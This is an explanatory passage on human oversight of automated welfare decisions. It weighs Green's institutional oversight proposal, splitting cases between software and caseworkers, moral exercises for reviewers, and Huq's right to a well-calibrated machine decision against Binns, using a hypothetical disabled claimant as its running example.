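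Some people prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey in which respondents chose an algorithm over a person 52.2% of the time, though their choice depended on how the algorithm worked. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a traffic officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the local police were Black. An agency can learn which its claimants prefer only by asking them, and it may need to offer both.

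### Making the agency justify the system first

A hearing helps after someone has built the system. Ben Green, whose criticism of 41 human-oversight policies appeared earlier, wants the argument to happen before an agency uses the system. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report defending both the algorithm and the way people will work with it. The agency first checks whether the use should be banned outright, as Green thinks police facial recognition should be. If not, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Trustworthy here means that tests have shown the algorithm to be accurate and fair, and outsiders can examine its code and data. Green combines the two as follows.

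| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with an algorithm only where research shows it helps | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or wholly decides | People decide, with an algorithm only where research shows it helps |

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency must then show by experiment that they can do what the plan expects of them. Green suggests testing members of the public in a laboratory first, which is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would do the job. The report must also explain how the agency will monitor this work afterwards, for example by recording overrides and checking whether staff are losing their sense of responsibility.

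In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology.

Ruth's agency would struggle with the first stage. Its records can show whether she attended in March, but judging whether her absence is a good enough reason to stop a disabled woman's income needs a lot of discretion, so according to Green's table, a person should decide. The agency would also have to run its experiment with reviewers who have ninety seconds and cannot open the file, and publish the results.

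The proposal mainly reduces the bureaucratic distance that comes from hierarchy. A director who has to defend a system in public before it starts must find out what it will do to people, and can't easily blame a reviewer later for failing at a task the tests showed to be impossible. The evidence is indirect, since Green argues from the failures of existing policies and doesn't report a trial of his own procedure. The proposal also relies on honest reports, which Australia's Cabinet did not get before Robodebt.

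One objection is that all this delays useful systems. If a program would wrongly refuse 200 fewer people a month than the staff do, a nine-month review means 1,800 more wrong refusals. Some legal scholars propose a duty to automate where a machine outperforms people. The public can also reject a tool that works. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where a program was very good at identifying defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents, went back to human judgement, and found far fewer defective pipes.

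Green would apply the procedure only above some threshold of risk, and locating a bad pipe needs so little discretion that, under his table, a trustworthy algorithm would do most of the work. Flint's residents could still have voted it down. Delay also does less harm than it seems when nobody yet knows whether the program is better than the staff, as is usual before testing. An agency could shorten the wait by running the program silently beside its staff and comparing the results, while claimants continue to get decisions in the old way. A harder problem is that a supplier may replace its model before the tests are finished, and the results of Green's experiments would then apply to a system that no longer exists.

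### Sorting cases by what is at stake

An agency can also divide the work between people and machines differently. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a person should decide and a machine should check. Another option is to automate only the decisions that favour the claimant, and leave refusals and cases involving vulnerable people to staff. California's rule on denials of medical treatment already works this way.

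At Ruth's agency, the software would renew straightforward claims by itself but could not stop a payment. When a claimant missed a reassessment, the case would go to a caseworker, who would phone the claimant before doing anything else. If the caseworker then decided to stop the payment, the software could check that decision.

This arrangement could give staff much more time for each case they handle. Suppose the agency handles 1,000 reassessments a day and spends 15 minutes on each, or 250 hours in all. If software renews 800 of them, the same staff have 75 minutes for each of the other 200, enough to read the file, phone the hospital and think. But the benefit depends on keeping the staff, and an agency under pressure to save money may dismiss four-fifths of them, leaving 15 minutes for each of those 200 cases.

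*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a way to choose which cases need this attention, by looking at how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is about her, and how much harm it could do. Ruth's case would qualify on all three grounds, because the rule uses only her attendance, the agency doesn't know why she stayed away, and she could lose her home.

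"Favourable" needs a careful definition. A program that renews Ruth's benefit at a lower rate has partly refused her, so any reduction should count as a refusal. A generous decision can also turn harsh later, as it did for Dutch parents when the tax authority demanded back years of childcare benefit. And a rule that sends vulnerable claimants to a person protects only those whose vulnerability is on file, as Ruth's diagnosis is. A man who has just become homeless may look like any other claimant who failed to turn up.

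Sorting cases this way reduces the distance that comes from rigid rules, and some physical distance if the caseworker phones or visits. There is some evidence that people would find it fair. In one study described by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, public employees thought human decisions were fairer for complex tasks and algorithmic ones fairer for simple tasks. But in another study they describe, people thought algorithms were fairer when the consequences were severe, contrary to what this division of labour assumes.

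### Moral exercises for overseers

Training for reviewers usually covers how the system works and how it fails. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) tried to train moral judgement instead, by adapting how early monastic communities made decisions together.

Participants read about a particular AI system. Each writes down the risk that worries them most and one recommendation. They then sit in a circle and take turns reading their notes aloud, without explaining or defending them, while the others write down what they hear as exactly as they can. Finally, each person picks a recommendation someone else made. In the longest version, small groups then agree on a ranking.

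The researchers ran three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of an Italian technology company, 20 people at an academic workshop and 15 university students. The employees discussed an assistant their company was building, and on average rated the exercise 4.2 out of 5 for encouraging ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness. The company used the results in developing the assistant. The workshop participants, who discussed a fictional university, tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "human in the loop".

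The pilots involved few people, most of whom had chosen to take part, and the researchers moderated the sessions themselves. Only the company's employees filled in a questionnaire. The pilots show that people will do the exercise and like it, but nobody measured whether participants oversaw an AI system any better afterwards.

In the pilots, many participants shortened other people's words to keywords, although the task was to record them faithfully. Similarly, a claimant's account of a bad month can become "did not attend" in a file. An exercise that made reviewers notice themselves doing this could reduce the moral distance that comes from paperwork and fixed categories, particularly if some of the people reading aloud were claimants. It would do little about hierarchy. Taylor already saw what was wrong with Robodebt, but the people above her ignored what she wrote.

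### A better machine or a human judge?

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its probabilities come true at the stated rate. For example, if it rates a group of claimants as 90% likely to have lost their entitlement, about 90% of them have lost it. Huq's proposed right also includes due process, privacy and equality.

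He examines the reasons people give for a right to a human decision. He argues that accuracy doesn't support the right, because machines often make fewer mistakes than people at the tasks both can do. An interest in taking part or in hearing reasons doesn't support it either, since a court or benefits office run by people may be just as baffling to the person going through it. Dignity also doesn't clearly favour people, because an official who judges Ruth in two minutes, and perhaps takes a dislike to her, may humiliate her more than a program would.

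Huq concedes that a human review can rescue someone like the Arkansas woman. But he worries that if agencies respond to every complaint by sending the case to a person, over time they will have less reason to repair the program, and the next claimant will suffer the same error. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his aim as improving the machines rather than replacing them with people. On this view, Ruth's agency should spend its money on getting hospital records into the program, which would protect every claimant in hospital, including those who never complain.

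Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the opposite view on grounds of individual justice, the idea that each case should be judged on its own merits, not by generalising from earlier ones. He argues that only human judgement can provide this. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that relying on what can be counted changes the decision itself. They also accept that people often review algorithms' output badly, so they are not defending the use of reviewers who can only approve or reject it.

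A perfectly calibrated program can still lead an agency to treat someone unjustly. Suppose the program rates 1,000 claimants as 90% likely to have lost their entitlement, and 900 of them have. Ruth is one of the other 100. The probability was accurate, but she can still object that the agency acted on it without asking her. Huq could reply that the right he proposes includes due process, and that it also covers equality if most of the 100 are disabled. The agency could then fix the problem with hospital stays. But next year Ruth may miss an appointment because her sister has died, which nobody will have thought to include in the data.

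Binns's ideal is difficult to meet in full, because people generalise too. A good caseworker suspects that Ruth was ill because he has known other people with multiple sclerosis who missed appointments. But he can change his mind when she tells him something that fits none of his categories, provided the rules let him act on it. That takes a conversation with someone who has discretion. An agency could offer one whenever it plans to refuse someone, and still let software renew the other cases.

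The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Huq would keep machines away from decisions that involve morally charged judgements and from those where there is nothing suitable to predict. A program can estimate the probability that Ruth still qualifies. But whether to cut off a sick woman's income before hearing from her is a moral question, so that decision may belong to a person under his own exception.

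A well-calibrated program could treat Ruth correctly without reducing moral distance, and she might well settle for that. But she could not tell from her own letter whether the program was well calibrated, because calibration depends on what happened to thousands of other claimants. A regulator or court would have to obtain their records for her, whereas she could ask for a hearing herself.
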